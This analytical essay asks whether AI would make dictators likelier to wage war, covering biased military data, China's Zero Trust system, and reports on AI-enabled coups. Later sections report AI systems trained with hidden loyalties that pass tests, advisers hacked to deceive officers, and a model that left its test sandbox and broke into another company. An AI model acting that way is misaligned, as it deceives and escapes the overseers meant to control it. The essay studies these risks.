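Random errors mostly cancel out when a program averages many reports. The standard error, which measures how far these errors are likely to shift the average, is 15 divided by the square root of 100, or 1.5. A program with no information about the inflation would report to the ruler that readiness was almost certainly between 81 and 87.

If the army collected 10,000 reports with the same bias, the standard error would fall to 0.15, but the average would still be 84. A ruler who trusted that figure would overestimate his chance of winning. Similarly, 10,000 simulated battles can all contain the same mistake.

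The inflation can also enter the system through its training data. Suppose engineers build software that estimates readiness from accurate measurements of fuel use, spare parts and hours of driving. They still need to train it on examples of units whose readiness has already been graded. If they take those grades from the reports that frightened officers inflated, the software will learn to predict the grade that would reach the ruler, and it will rate the average unit at 84.

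A program that detects anomalies could then make honesty riskier. If the reports it was trained on average 84 with a standard deviation of 15, a unit whose report of 50 arrives uninflated is more than two standard deviations below the average. The program might flag that unit for investigation and none of the units that inflated their reports. Officers would quickly learn to inflate theirs, which would make the next year's training data worse. This is the 2022 feedback loop in an army, though there is no public evidence that any army has built such a program.

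### Which military data can be checked

The example assumes that most sources are biased in the same direction and that the system has no independent check.

The first condition often fails. A commander who wants more fuel or spare parts gains by claiming to be short of them. If half the units overstated their readiness by 24 points and the other half understated theirs by 24, the average would be about right even though each report was wrong. A bias that all units share does limited harm if it is constant. If every unit overstates its readiness by 24 points, a ruler who knows this can subtract them, and one who doesn't can still tell which units are better. The harm is greater when the worst units exaggerate most, because he may then send them first.

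The second condition is also easier to break than it looks, because a small independent check can be enough. If inspectors arrived unannounced at ten of the 100 units, and their ratings had the same random error as the units' reports but no inflation, the reports for those ten units would be 24 points higher on average than the inspectors' ratings. The standard error would be 6.7, so a gap that large would be very unlikely to be due to chance. Ten honest inspections would reveal an error that 10,000 dishonest reports would not, much as Twitter posts helped Yang's software when more Weibo posts did not. But the inspectors must be honest, and they may have reason to inflate their ratings too, since they work for the same ruler.

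The system also has to use the check properly. A second estimate, from satellite images and fuel meters, might put average readiness at 60 with a standard error of 6. A common way to combine two estimates is to weight each by the inverse of its squared standard error. The officers' reports, with a standard error of 1.5, then get 16 times the weight, and the combined estimate is 82.6, close to the officers' own figure. A better system would first test whether the two estimates could both be right. They are nearly four standard errors apart, so it would report a contradiction instead of an average. The engineers choose between these designs, and a general who has to present the result may strongly prefer the one that averages.

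Readiness grades, exercise results and reports on morale come closest to meeting both conditions. Subordinates write them, the same superiors reward or punish all the writers, and few outsiders can check them. Lim worries most about systems that depend on such records. Supply records are somewhat more reliable because a depot and a unit both record the same fuel delivery, but that check fails if they are stealing the fuel together.

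Data from sensors mostly avoid this problem, as Lim accepts. A system that tracks submarines or finds targets in images does not rely mainly on readiness reports, which can be inflated. Many of the tenders that Probasco and colleagues studied were for such systems. But sensors can fail for more ordinary reasons. Satellite images can show how many trucks are in a depot but not whether their engines start. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* cites Chinese experts who worried about how the PLA collects and manages data, its high-end sensors and its weak testing practices.

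Information about the enemy comes partly from foreign newspapers, public budgets and commercial satellites, and the people who produce it have no reason to fear the dictator. But the enemy can plant errors in it. The Decoder reports that Georgetown researchers have warned that militaries might flood social media with false signals to deceive an opponent's AI. FPRI recommends that the United States and its allies plant false indicators in the public sources that China's systems read. Farrell and colleagues considered feeding false information to autocracies and advised against it, because democracies would also suffer from the bad decisions that followed. Their caution seems right where war is concerned, because a deception that makes the defender look weaker could persuade a ruler to attack.

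Whether people will fight is much harder to observe than how many trucks they have. The ruler's own officers have reason to overstate their men's resolve, and analysts who know what he wants to hear have reason to understate the enemy's. Satellite images don't show resolve, so an AI system would have to infer it for both sides from reports, surveys, intercepted conversations and past wars. There may be no good independent check on these estimates until the fighting starts.

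## The view that AI would make a dictator more capable

A dictator who knows the real state of his army and has a good plan for using it can be more dangerous than one who believes flattering reports. Deluded rulers tend to start wars that go badly for them. On this view, AI would correct some of a ruler's mistakes and supply some of the ability his loyal but mediocre officers lack. He could then win wars he would otherwise have lost or never dared to start.

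### Checking a brigade against its own records

The argument relies on data that people produce in the course of other work, not as reports to the ruler. Suppose a brigade claims that 80 of its 100 tanks took part in last month's exercise. The depot logged how much fuel it issued, the finance office recorded which engine parts it paid for, and a satellite photographed the training ground. The security service may also have recorded one mechanic telling another that half the engines won't start. If the fuel was enough for only 45 tanks and the photographs show about 45, the ruler can tell that the brigade's claim is false without anyone in the chain of command telling him.

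A team of analysts could check a few brigades this way without AI, but software could check every brigade every week, because it can transcribe the calls, count the vehicles in the photographs and match the invoices to the fuel much faster than people can.

Whether this works depends on who keeps the records. Suppose the brigade's commander has a 50 percent chance of getting any one record falsified. If four independent offices keep the four records, he has about a 6 percent chance (0.5⁴) of getting them all falsified. If all four offices answer to the same corrupt general, his chance may still be 50 percent. Dictators often maintain rival security services to guard against coups, and those rivals could also provide independent records.

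Better detection would also lead officers to report more honestly, even if the ruler punished those who admit problems as harshly as before. If software helped inspectors catch one lie in two instead of one in ten, the punishment for lying would have to be only twice as bad as the punishment for admitting the truth, rather than ten times as bad, to deter lying.

### China's Zero Trust system

The Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Communist Party's internal discipline bodies built a system of this kind to monitor civilian officials, and the researchers who worked on it called it Zero Trust. Chen reported in the South China Morning Post, in *Is China’s corruption-busting AI system ‘Zero Trust’ being turned off*, that the system had caught 8,721 officials since 2012 in only 30 counties and cities.

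Zero Trust could search more than 150 protected central and local government databases. It mapped each official's family and friends and looked for sudden increases in savings, new cars, and bids for government contracts in any of their names. It then estimated the probability that a transaction was corrupt and alerted the authorities if the result passed a set level. Discipline officials had trained it by tagging, by hand, patterns in the data that they knew from old cases. Some officials fabricated data, but the system could compare several sources and flag discrepancies. According to the researchers, it could also use satellite images to check whether money for a village road had been spent on the road or taken by an official.

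The total of 8,721 does not show that Zero Trust caught many people whom ordinary investigators would have missed. Chen also reports an estimate that the authorities had disciplined more than 1.4 million party members and government employees since Xi came to power in 2012. The 30 localities made up about 1 percent of the country's administrative area, so an even spread of cases would put roughly 14,000 of them there. The spread is certainly not even, so the comparison is rough. Nobody published the system's rate of false alarms. One researcher said that it was usually right but bad at explaining how it reached its conclusions, so a person had to work closely with it.

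By 2019 Mayang county, Huaihua city and Li county, all in Hunan province, had switched the system off. One researcher suggested that these governments "may not feel quite comfortable with the new technology". A discipline official in Ningxiang, also in Hunan, said his agency was one of the few still using it and was under enormous pressure. Elsewhere, officials objected that no law authorised a computer to search sensitive databases. The researchers had run the trial in poor, remote places to avoid provoking powerful bureaucrats, and they now saw little hope of extending it to the whole country. Chen's account of why governments dropped the system comes from people who built or operated it, since none of the local authorities answered his questions.

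Most of the officials also kept their jobs, receiving only a warning or a minor penalty. The Ningxiang official said the aim was to save people at an early stage of corruption. That may have been sincere, but leniency was also practical, because a government that dismissed everyone the software flagged would soon run short of officials.

Xi had repeatedly called for big data and AI in government, yet a county could still shut down a system that his own party's discipline bodies had helped to build. Perhaps he could not protect it, or did not think it worth defending. He may also have had reasons not to want it used everywhere. When many officials are corrupt, a ruler can choose whom to punish, and a program that reports all of them makes that choice harder to disguise.

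The party has used AI against corruption despite the resistance. In *AI-Powered Anti-Corruption Drive* (2025), Stefanie Kam of RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, describes how investigators in the city of Suihua used DeepSeek to find that three dead people were still receiving old-age subsidies. In another case, she writes, DeepSeek took 72 hours to trace bribes through 20 shell companies, which would have taken three months by hand. Reuters' *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding* reports that eight Chinese agencies have since issued guidelines for using AI to detect rigged tenders. It also reports that investigators detained an administrator of state-owned assets in Zhejiang province in January 2025 after AI flagged several tenders, and that a court later sentenced him to two and a half years in prison. These are mostly successes that Chinese authorities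 chose to publicise, and they involve subsidy cheats and middlemen, who rank far below the people who advise Xi on war.

Political scientists disagree about how much officials will be able to resist in future. Nagawa, in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* (2026), expects autocrats with AI surveillance to root out officials who leak, delay or refuse to cooperate. Lian, in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (2026), argues that surveillance does not guarantee enforcement, because the people who must act on what the ruler sees can still shirk or disobey.

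Zero Trust fits Lian's argument, but corruption is a harder case than war. A ruler who learns that his officials are stealing needs other officials to investigate, try and replace them, whereas a ruler who learns that his army is too weak to invade can simply not give the order. Obstructive officials make it harder for him to use the truth to improve his army than to avoid a bad war, because officers have to accept the new plan, train for it and stop stealing fuel.

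### The "virtual Bismarck"

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, considers far more powerful systems. He asks what could happen if someone controlled a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", his phrase for a very large number of AI systems cleverer than human experts. He lists four ways these systems could help someone seize or keep power: fully autonomous weapons, surveillance, propaganda and strategic advice. An AI strategist, which he calls a "virtual Bismarck", could work out how to combine the first three and probably invent methods he has not thought of. He expects powerful AI to substantially improve diplomacy, military strategy, research and economic strategy.

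Amodei then asks which of the four a democracy may use. He calls it "entirely illegitimate" for a democracy to use AI for mass surveillance of its own people or mass propaganda against them. He finds strategic advice and autonomous weapons harder to rule out because a democracy may need them to defend itself against an autocracy, so he asks for great care, close scrutiny and guardrails. His main fear about these two is that a handful of people could run an army without anyone else's cooperation. He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party and wants to deny it the chips it would need for any of the four, including strategic advice.

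Legitimate and illegitimate uses of advice can look the same, which makes misuse harder to recognise than mass surveillance of a population. For example, officers planning the defence of a river crossing have to work out how an attacker would supply his troops on the far bank, and an attacker needs the same answer.

Amodei offers no test showing that AI improves strategy in real wars, and his argument is about systems he expects, not ones he describes as already in use. He also has a commercial interest in the subject. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that Anthropic has a contract worth up to $200 million with the American defence department, and that critics such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun accuse it of exaggerating dangers to win regulation that would hurt open models. This interest is a reason to check his argument, but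 it doesn't refute it.

*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* gives a better reason for doubt, which is that wars are rare. But an army that gets its ammunition to the right place and repairs its tanks faster has a better chance of winning, even if its general staff estimates that chance as badly as before. AI is most likely to help with this kind of work first, and a dictator would not need a datacenter of geniuses for it.

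Otto von Bismarck, the Prussian chancellor who united Germany through three short wars, also knew when to stop fighting. After the victory over Austria in 1866, he dissuaded his king from marching on Vienna. An AI adviser as good as Bismarck would sometimes tell a ruler not to fight. But the ruler could ignore that advice, or get rid of the AI more easily than Wilhelm II dismissed Bismarck in 1890.

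### Better information and better capability

Correcting a ruler's beliefs and strengthening his army can have opposite effects on whether he attacks. With the earlier invented numbers (a prize worth 100, peace worth 40 and losses of 15 from fighting), a ruler would think attacking worthwhile if he put his chance of winning above 0.55.

| Case | True chance of winning | Chance the ruler believes | Value he expects from attacking | Decision |
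|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident ruler | 0.50 | 0.65 | 50 | Attacks |
| The same ruler with accurate advice | 0.50 | 0.50 | 35 | Does not attack |
| Accurate advice and a stronger army | 0.60 | 0.60 | 45 | Attacks |
| Ruler who underrates his strong army | 0.60 | 0.50 | 35 | Does not attack |

The overconfident ruler expects 50 from war, but with an even chance of victory it is worth only 35 on average, 5 less than he had at peace. Accurate advice prevents that mistake and spares his neighbour an invasion. If AI then raises his actual chance of winning from 0.50 to 0.60, he attacks even though he judges his odds correctly. Any actual improvement of more than five percentage points is enough to make him attack despite accurate advice. A plan that reduced his losses from fighting could have the same effect.

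Accurate information can also lead to war. The ruler in the last row would attack if he learned his army's true strength, which generals who don't want to fight may have hidden from him. But dictators are more likely to be overconfident than underconfident, so the truth would restrain them more often than encourage them.

The example assumes that the ruler believes the accurate figure when he sees it, which experiments on how people respond to AI advice could test. Nobody has measured either effect in an actual dictatorship, so their sizes are unknown. The restraining effect could plausibly come first, because software can already count tanks in photographs, while an army may take years to learn a new way of fighting.

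### What the neighbour would do

The neighbour also responds to changes in the dictator's strength. Once his true chance of winning is 0.60, attacking is worth 45 to him, and he will stay at peace if the neighbour makes concessions that raise the value of peace above 45, such as giving up a strip of territory or abandoning an alliance. AI would then have helped the dictator gain something he could not have obtained before, even without a war.

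The neighbour has to notice that the dictator has become stronger before making that bargain. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles and that assessments of its abilities are often wrong. Two governments could look at the same systems and reach different conclusions about who would win. One side might also enter a crisis without knowing that the other had already broken into its computers. The paper is about a race between the United States and China to build AI more intelligent than people, but ordinary planning systems are also hard to count. Rendall and his colleagues acknowledge that AI might also reduce misperception and help to monitor arms agreements.

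A neighbour that does notice may decide to fight before the ruler gets any stronger. In Fearon's example, two parties are dividing $100, and each has an even chance of winning a war that would cost them $20 apiece. If AI will raise the ruler's chance to 60 percent next year, fighting is worth 50 − 20 = $30 to the neighbour today but only 40 − 20 = $20 next year. The ruler could then offer the neighbour as little as $21, and it would still prefer the bargain to war. If the ruler pays it nothing this year, the neighbour does better by fighting now. The ruler could promise to leave it at least $31 next year, but nothing would hold him to the promise once he was stronger.

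Amodei is not confident that nuclear weapons would deter a state with very powerful AI, which might find ways to locate and strike submarines or attack the satellites that detect launches. Rendall and colleagues report that Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence designed them. They add that unjustified fears of a first strike could still make governments quick to shoot in a crisis. A dictator might therefore provoke an attack by boasting about an AI system that doesn't work.

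### False alarms and missed threats

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026), an article about repression, argues that more AI cannot give an autocrat the kind of control he wants. Any program that labels people as risky needs a threshold. A low threshold leads the police to arrest many innocent people, which makes new enemies for the regime, while a high one leads them to miss real opponents.

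The problem is worse because real opponents are rare. In one of their examples, a system that is 99 percent accurate scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats. It will probably find all or nearly all of them, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one flagged person in a thousand is a threat. Citizens also learn to avoid whatever the program looks for. Local officials hide incidents if the leadership demands stability, or exaggerate threats if it demands vigilance.

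Anastasopoulos and Lian overstate their case when they conclude that no amount of computing power can change this arithmetic. If the system wrongly flagged one innocent person in 10,000 instead of one in 100, the false alarms would fall from 10,000 to 100, few enough for the police to investigate by hand. The trade-off would still exist, but it would matter much less.

An army that watches for an enemy attack faces a similar trade-off. Suppose a neighbour attacks once in 30 years, and a warning system that is 99 percent accurate gives one verdict a day. Over roughly 11,000 days it will raise about 110 false alarms and probably one true one. Each alarm has only about a 0.9 percent chance of being real, but the staff has to examine fewer than four a year. False alarms are much less likely to overwhelm a government when it watches a few foreign armies than when it watches millions of citizens.

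The errors themselves cost far more. Let A be the cost of mobilising for nothing and M the cost of being unprepared for a real attack. Mobilising makes sense when the probability of an attack exceeds

A / (A + M)

If being caught unprepared is 50 times as bad as mobilising needlessly, the ruler should mobilise when the probability of attack exceeds about 2 percent. A single alarm, which puts the probability at 0.9 percent, justifies checking but not mobilising. If a second system, equally accurate and with independent errors, also raises the alarm that day, the probability rises to about 47 percent and the ruler should mobilise. The neighbour may then see his troops moving, conclude that he is about to attack, and strike first. A ruler who expects to die if he is defeated may consider being caught unprepared so much worse than mobilising needlessly that he mobilises on a single alarm.

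Enemies adapt, as citizens do. In the spring of 1973 Israel took costly precautions against an Egyptian attack that did not come. Egypt held more exercises, and when its army prepared a real attack in October, Israel mobilised too late. Better image recognition would not have revealed what the Egyptian government intended, because the troops near the canal looked much the same whether they were exercising or preparing to attack.

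The objection in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* therefore applies to warning systems, but not to planning an attack. A program that calculates how many trucks a division needs has no alarm threshold, and its mistakes show up as late deliveries, which the army can count and correct.

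## The view that AI would replace the people who can refuse an order

A ruler needs people to carry out a plan of attack. They are involved at the last of the five steps in his decision, which is where AI would matter most on the third view. If machines did the work of his officers and soldiers, he could go to war on bad information and a poor plan, and nobody below him could stop him.

### Why a dictator needs other people

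A ruler who wants to seize a neighbour's province needs staff officers to write the movement orders, railway officials to find the wagons, crews to load and fire the guns, and police to keep order in the capital while the army is away. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a few people could use AI to seize a state, starts from this dependence on other people. Armed force requires soldiers, government requires officials and an economy requires workers, so each of these groups holds some power even under a dictator.

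Open refusal is the most dangerous way for an officer to resist an order, and probably the rarest. He can also ask for the order in writing, claim a fuel shortage, warn a foreign embassy, or do his job badly.

An isolated refusal often achieves little. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead China's 38th Group Army into Beijing against protesters. A military court sent him to prison for five years, and his troops went in under other officers. In 2022 Russia's national guard dismissed 115 of its members for refusing to fight in Ukraine. A court in Nalchik upheld the dismissals, and the war continued. Refusal by many people at once can bring down a ruler. The Romanian army changed sides the day after a crowd jeered Ceaușescu, and he lost power within hours.

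Soldiers are probably also more willing to shoot foreigners than fellow citizens, so their reluctance to follow orders is a weaker check on a foreign attack than on a massacre at home. In the summer of 1938 General Ludwig Beck, chief of the German army's general staff, believed an attack on Czechoslovakia would start a war Germany would lose. He urged the senior generals to resign together. Many shared his fears, but they would not join him, so he resigned alone and Hitler kept the resignation secret. Forethought says human reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders has been a crucial check on power throughout history. That seems right for coups and crackdowns, but Beck's failure is a reason to expect a weaker check in foreign wars.

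### Three routes to a coup

Forethought's April 2025 report is about AI systems that surpass the best human experts at strategy, weapons design and hacking, and that can control robots able to fully replace soldiers. No such systems existed at the time, but the report cited many researchers and industry leaders who thought the systems could plausibly arrive within five or ten years. It described three ways the systems could help someone take over a state.

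One way to replace people who can refuse an order is to make AI systems openly loyal to a single person. A head of state could insist, as commander-in-chief, that military robots obey him. In one of Forethought's scenarios, engineers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but never specify which takes priority. The robots then carry out some of his illegal orders. Forethought doesn't expect AI to be slavishly loyal by default, because many people will press for systems that respect the law. It worries that a war scare could lead an army to deploy the robots before anyone has settled whether the law takes priority.

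Another danger is that the people who build a system could give it a hidden loyalty, training it to pass every test and then act for them once the army depends on it. Each generation of AI might help to build the next, so one compromised system could pass the loyalty on. Researchers have already trained models that conceal a behaviour until a trigger appears, but Forethought describes today's versions as basic and easy to detect.

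The remaining route is exclusive access. A few executives or officials could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan, persuade, hack or design weapons while their opponents had nothing comparable. This route doesn't require the army to have automated anything.

### From a coup to an invasion

A dictator who orders an attack already holds the power that a coup plotter wants, so each route would serve him differently than it would serve a plotter.

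Open loyalty is the most useful kind to a dictator. He can demand it without hiding anything, because his army is supposed to obey the head of state. One of Forethought's main safeguards, training AI to follow the law, would hardly restrain him, because he writes the law and an order to invade would normally be legal under it. Forethought also raises the idea of a rule that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens. That might stop a president from using robots against his parliament, but he could still use them to invade a neighbouring country.

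Hidden loyalty, by contrast, is mostly a danger to the dictator. If a minister, an engineer or a supplier had secretly made the army's software obey someone else, the dictator might not find out until he ordered an attack or his own drones targeted him. Dictators have traditionally divided their armed forces among rival commanders so that nobody controls enough of them to take over. A single automated army would remove that protection, because whoever captured its command system would control the whole army. Forethought advises democracies to buy military AI from several independent providers, and a cautious dictator might do the same for his own safety.

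Exclusive access to an AI system would help a dictator get around reluctant people. He could plan a war with the system and a few aides, and tell his generals too late for them to organise against it. Fewer people would know enough to warn anyone. But keeping his generals uninformed would not weaken the neighbouring country he planned to attack, which may have AI of its own.

The report's historical evidence about force also applies poorly to invasions. Coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep the rest of the army from intervening, mostly by convincing other soldiers that the coup had already won. An invader faces an army that intends to fight, so he can't take a province with a few battalions. He would have to automate far more of his forces than a plotter would before he could do without his soldiers' consent.

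### Twenty people or three

Suppose an attack order needs 20 people to comply, and each refuses with probability 0.1. If they decide independently, the chance that the order goes through is

0.9²⁰ = 0.12

If AI takes over the work of 17 of them, the chance is

0.9³ = 0.73

The order used to fail most of the time and now usually succeeds, although none of the people has become more obedient. This is the simplest form of the third view. The numbers in this example are invented, and two of the assumptions behind them are doubtful.

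In the calculation, any of the 20 can block the order by refusing, but someone who refuses can be replaced, as the Chinese army replaced General Xu. Suppose each of them has a deputy who takes over if he refuses, and that the deputy also refuses with probability 0.1. A post then blocks the order only if both refuse, which happens with probability 0.01, so the order gets through all 20 posts with probability 0.99²⁰, or 0.82. A ruler who can quickly promote deputies gains more from them than from replacing 17 people with machines. Promoting deputies still takes time, though, and the delay can matter if the attack depends on surprise.

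Nor do people refuse independently. They hear the same news and watch the same ruler. Suppose that nine times out of ten he looks secure, and each person refuses with probability 0.01. The other time he looks weak, and each refuses with probability 0.91. Each person still refuses one time in ten on average, but the chance that the order goes through is now quite different:

| People who must comply | Independent refusals | Refusals that depend on how secure the ruler looks |
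|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.87 |

Cutting the number of people who must comply from 20 to three raises the ruler's chance of success by 61 percentage points in one column and by 14 in the other. The second increase is smaller because compliance there depends on how secure the ruler looks. Almost everyone obeys when he looks secure, and when he looks weak, three people are almost as likely to stop him as 20, because the chance that all three comply is less than one in a thousand.

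Whether an officer refuses an order can also depend on how many others refuse. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how much one person can affect what a crowd does. Suppose, applying his reasoning to 20 officers, that one will refuse whatever happens, another will refuse if he sees one refusal, another if he sees two, and so on. All 20 end up refusing. But if a machine that obeys replaces the officer who needed to see only one refusal, the next officer, who needs to see two, sees only one and complies. So does everyone after him, leaving only one officer who refuses.

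That chain works only if officers can see what the others do. Anastasopoulos and Lian use the economist Timur Kuran's term "preference falsification" for citizens who feign loyalty while hiding their grievances. Officers do this too, with more at stake. In one of Forethought's scenarios, plotters hack an AI adviser that most of the army uses and have it tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support. A dictator who owned such a system could weaken collective refusal before replacing any soldiers, by having it falsely tell each officer separately that all the others had already complied.

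### Petrov's night shift

The usual example of a human check on machines is Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defence forces. On the night of 26 September 1983 he was on duty at the command centre for the satellites that watched for American missile launches. The system signalled one launch and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm, and he was right. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flare of rockets.

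He later explained his reasoning to the journalist David Hoffman of the *Washington Post*. He had learned to expect an American first strike to be massive, so five missiles made no sense to him. He also distrusted the system, which was new. He was not certain and described his decision as partly a guess.

A rough calculation shows how strongly a report of only five missiles could count against a real attack. Suppose Petrov at first thought the alarm was as likely to be real as false, and that a real attack would begin with so few missiles one time in 1,000, while half of all false alarms would show so few. The odds of a real attack then fall from even to 0.001 / 0.5, or 1 to 500. These probabilities are invented, but Petrov's argument has this form. It relies on knowledge of how a nuclear war would start, which the satellite software did not use. Engineers could have built that knowledge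 into a program, and an officer without it might have passed the warning on.

Petrov was judging a report, at the first of the five steps. There was no order to attack for him to refuse, and he had no authority to launch anything. His superiors could have waited for ground-based radar, so it is unclear what would have happened if he had confirmed the launch. His case supports keeping people who can question a warning system. It is much weaker evidence that soldiers would disobey a ruler who had decided to attack, as the third view requires.

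### The Soviet "Dead Hand"

Soviet planners had meanwhile been working on a system that would need very few people. Perimeter, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand, went into service in 1985. Hoffman describes it in *The Dead Hand* (2009), which draws on interviews with Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on it. The leadership would activate it in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and the links to the General Staff failed, a small crew in a deep bunker could launch special rockets, which would fly across the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles.

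Perimeter is a real precedent for removing people from a chain of command. Its special rockets could replace many of the officers who would otherwise have had to receive the order and pass it on. The system followed a few simple conditions and did not use AI. Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version with no crew but rejected it because, even when planning for the destruction of their own government, they wanted somebody in the bunker who could decide not to fire.

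Perimeter was also meant for retaliation after the leaders were dead, so it gave a living ruler no way around generals who opposed a first strike. Yarynich thought it made a mistaken war less likely, because a leader who knew that retaliation was assured could wait when a warning looked doubtful. In the mobilisation rule from the previous section, Perimeter lowered M, the loss from being caught unprepared, so an attack had to be more probable before a leader should act. Although automation can remove a restraint on a ruler, it can therefore also reduce the pressure on him to act on a doubtful warning.

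### Watching subordinates and replacing them

*The AI Autocrat* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* essay by the political scientist Seva Gunitsky and the security technologist Bruce Schneier, gives one reply to the third view. It distinguishes between using AI to monitor people a ruler doesn't trust and using it to replace them.

Monitoring leaves the same people in place but makes it riskier for them to shirk. In the example with 20 people, if closer monitoring cut each one's chance of refusing from 0.1 to 0.02, an order would go through with probability 0.67. That is nearly as good for the ruler as replacing 17 of them. But monitoring mainly catches officers who stall or leak in secret. An officer who refuses to his superior's face, as General Xu did, can be detected without software. Officials may also be able to disable the monitoring, as those watched by Zero Trust, the Chinese anti-corruption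 system, were able to do.

Russian state television claims to have replaced people with AI. Two weeks after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Marina Ovsyannikova, an editor at Channel One, ran onto the set of the evening news with an anti-war sign. In 2024 Margarita Simonyan, who runs the state network RT, said that a significant proportion of its presenters did not exist and that AI had generated their faces and voices. Techdirt's *Editor-in-Chief of RT, Russia's Main Propaganda Network, Says Many of Its Presenters* (2024) reports her claim with open doubt, and she has an interest in making RT look advanced. Even if her claim is true, it gives only limited support to the view that AI would replace the people who can refuse an order. Ovsyannikova was an editor, and replacing presenters leaves editors and technicians in their jobs. Reading a script aloud is also easier to automate than commanding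 a brigade.

The Chinese army's newspaper keeps insisting that commanders have the final say. It justified this in a 2025 article, quoted by Lim, on the grounds that only a human commander can bear the risk and responsibility of war. That does not protect the right to refuse, because a commander can be formally responsible for an order that he would never dare to disobey.

Gunitsky and Schneier's main argument is that a ruler who replaces people with AI comes to depend instead on the engineers who build, maintain and retrain the systems. He can't judge their work himself. Gunitsky and Schneier call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the guards who protected Roman emperors and sometimes chose the next one. The engineers who run a surveillance system decide which threats it flags and how it presents them to the ruler. If a rival approached them, they could delay the alerts by a few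 hours, and the ruler might never learn why. Many of these engineers could be foreigners, since most dictatorships can't build the best systems themselves.

One calculation supports critics of this view. Twenty officers with deputies let an order through with probability 0.82, while three engineers whom nobody can replace let it through with probability 0.73, if each refuses as often as the officers do. By this measure, replacing the officers leaves the ruler slightly worse off, because it is hard to quickly replace the only person who understands the targeting software.

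But the ruler can choose three people more carefully than he can choose 20. He can pay them well, watch their families and pick them for loyalty, although the trade-off between loyalty and competence limits how far he can go. If each of the three refuses with probability 0.01, the order goes through about 97 times in 100. The engineers may also have finished their work long before the attack. A programmer who wrote a missile's guidance software five years ago can't refuse when it is fired, although one who updates drone software every week to counter enemy jamming still can.

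Many programmers left Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The government offered those who stayed deferments from conscription, cheap mortgages and tax breaks for their firms, and it exempted many of them from the mobilisation that September. It clearly thought they were hard to replace. But banks and telephone companies needed programmers too, not just the security services, so this doesn't show that the engineers behind any military system had power over Putin.

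### Who would hold the province?

Another reply starts with the people who carry out the orders, and with Lian's point that men with guns can still disobey, however much the ruler sees through his cameras.

As Anastasopoulos and Lian recount, Iran's government installed AI-driven cameras to catch women who broke the dress code, and women went on breaking it. The cameras also failed to keep millions of people off the streets in January 2026. The regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign Shia militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. This supports Lian's claim that enforcement required people. It is much less reassuring about whether people will refuse orders, because the regime found enough who were willing to shoot. Some of them came from abroad, and regimes have long used foreigners to replace soldiers who might sympathise with the crowd.

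If a ruler attacks a neighbour, the strength of Lian's reply depends on what the ruler wants. Holding ground takes many people. In *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (1995), the analyst James Quinlivan found that outside forces had needed around 20 soldiers or police per 1,000 inhabitants to restore order among a hostile population. If the border province has two million people, that is 40,000 soldiers or police. They have to search houses, guard bridges and staff checkpoints, and each of them can desert. Software could reduce the number, but drones can't yet search a cellar or run a town hall.

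A ruler who only wants to destroy something needs far fewer people. A small number of crews can launch a large salvo of missiles or long-range drones. They work far from the target and may not know what is there. With nuclear weapons, a few launch crews can already cause enormous destruction. Lian's point therefore applies more to occupying a neighbour than to bombarding it. Even so, a ruler who knew he couldn't hold the province might not think the bombardment worthwhile.

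The same division applies to repression at home while the army is away. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Co-Founder Warns Superintelligent AI Could Fuel a 'Totalitarian Nightmare'* reports Amodei's argument that repression with AI takes far fewer people than older methods. That is plausible for reading messages and finding dissidents, but Iran's experience suggests that a regime still needs many armed men once a large crowd has gathered.

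### If the machines needed nobody

Both replies assume that machines depend on people to maintain the software or do the physical work. Engineers would be dispensable if AI systems could repair and retrain themselves, and soldiers would be if robots could search houses and drive supply trucks. Forethought expects the AI it describes to do physical work too, and it cites a rough estimate that running a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour and could eventually cost less than $1. The estimate doesn't show whether the robot could clear a trench, and the report accepts that robots need significant technical progress before they match people at every task.

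The last few people matter much more than those the ruler removes first. In the example where refusals depend on how secure he looks, each person refuses with probability 0.91 when he looks weak. With 20 people, his order has no realistic chance of going through. With three, the chance is 0.07 percent, with one it is 9 percent, and with nobody left it is 100 percent. An army that has automated nine-tenths of its work may therefore be nearly as able to stop a failing ruler as before, provided the people who remain really are indispensable. Automating the remaining tenth could do much more harm, because it would leave nobody able to refuse.

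Machines that can operate without people might also disobey. Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan describe how OpenAI gave an unreleased model a hacking test in July 2026. Without being ordered to, the model left the isolated environment it was meant to stay in and broke into another company. A ruler who replaced his soldiers with copies of one model would also risk many of them failing at once. Officers rarely all make the same mistake at the same moment, but 20,000 drones running the same software could all stop, or all attack the wrong town, for the same reason.

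Farrell and colleagues argued against the historian Yuval Harari's claim that AI favours tyranny, but Harari also takes this danger furthest. His book *Nexus* (2024) warns dictators that an algorithm could take control of them. He writes that Roman emperors had more to fear from their own subordinates than from popular revolutions. His example is Tiberius, who withdrew to the island of Capri and for years heard much of his news through Sejanus, the commander of his guard, and this meant Sejanus could control the empire.

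Harari then imagines an algorithm that wakes a dictator in the night, tells him that his defence minister is planning to kill him, and asks for permission to kill the minister first. If the dictator always agrees to such requests, the algorithm decides who serves in his government, but if he never agrees, he may miss a real plot. An AI that learned to manipulate a democratic president would still have to deal with the legislature, the courts and the press, whereas in a one-man regime it would need to persuade only the dictator, who is already inclined to suspect his ministers.

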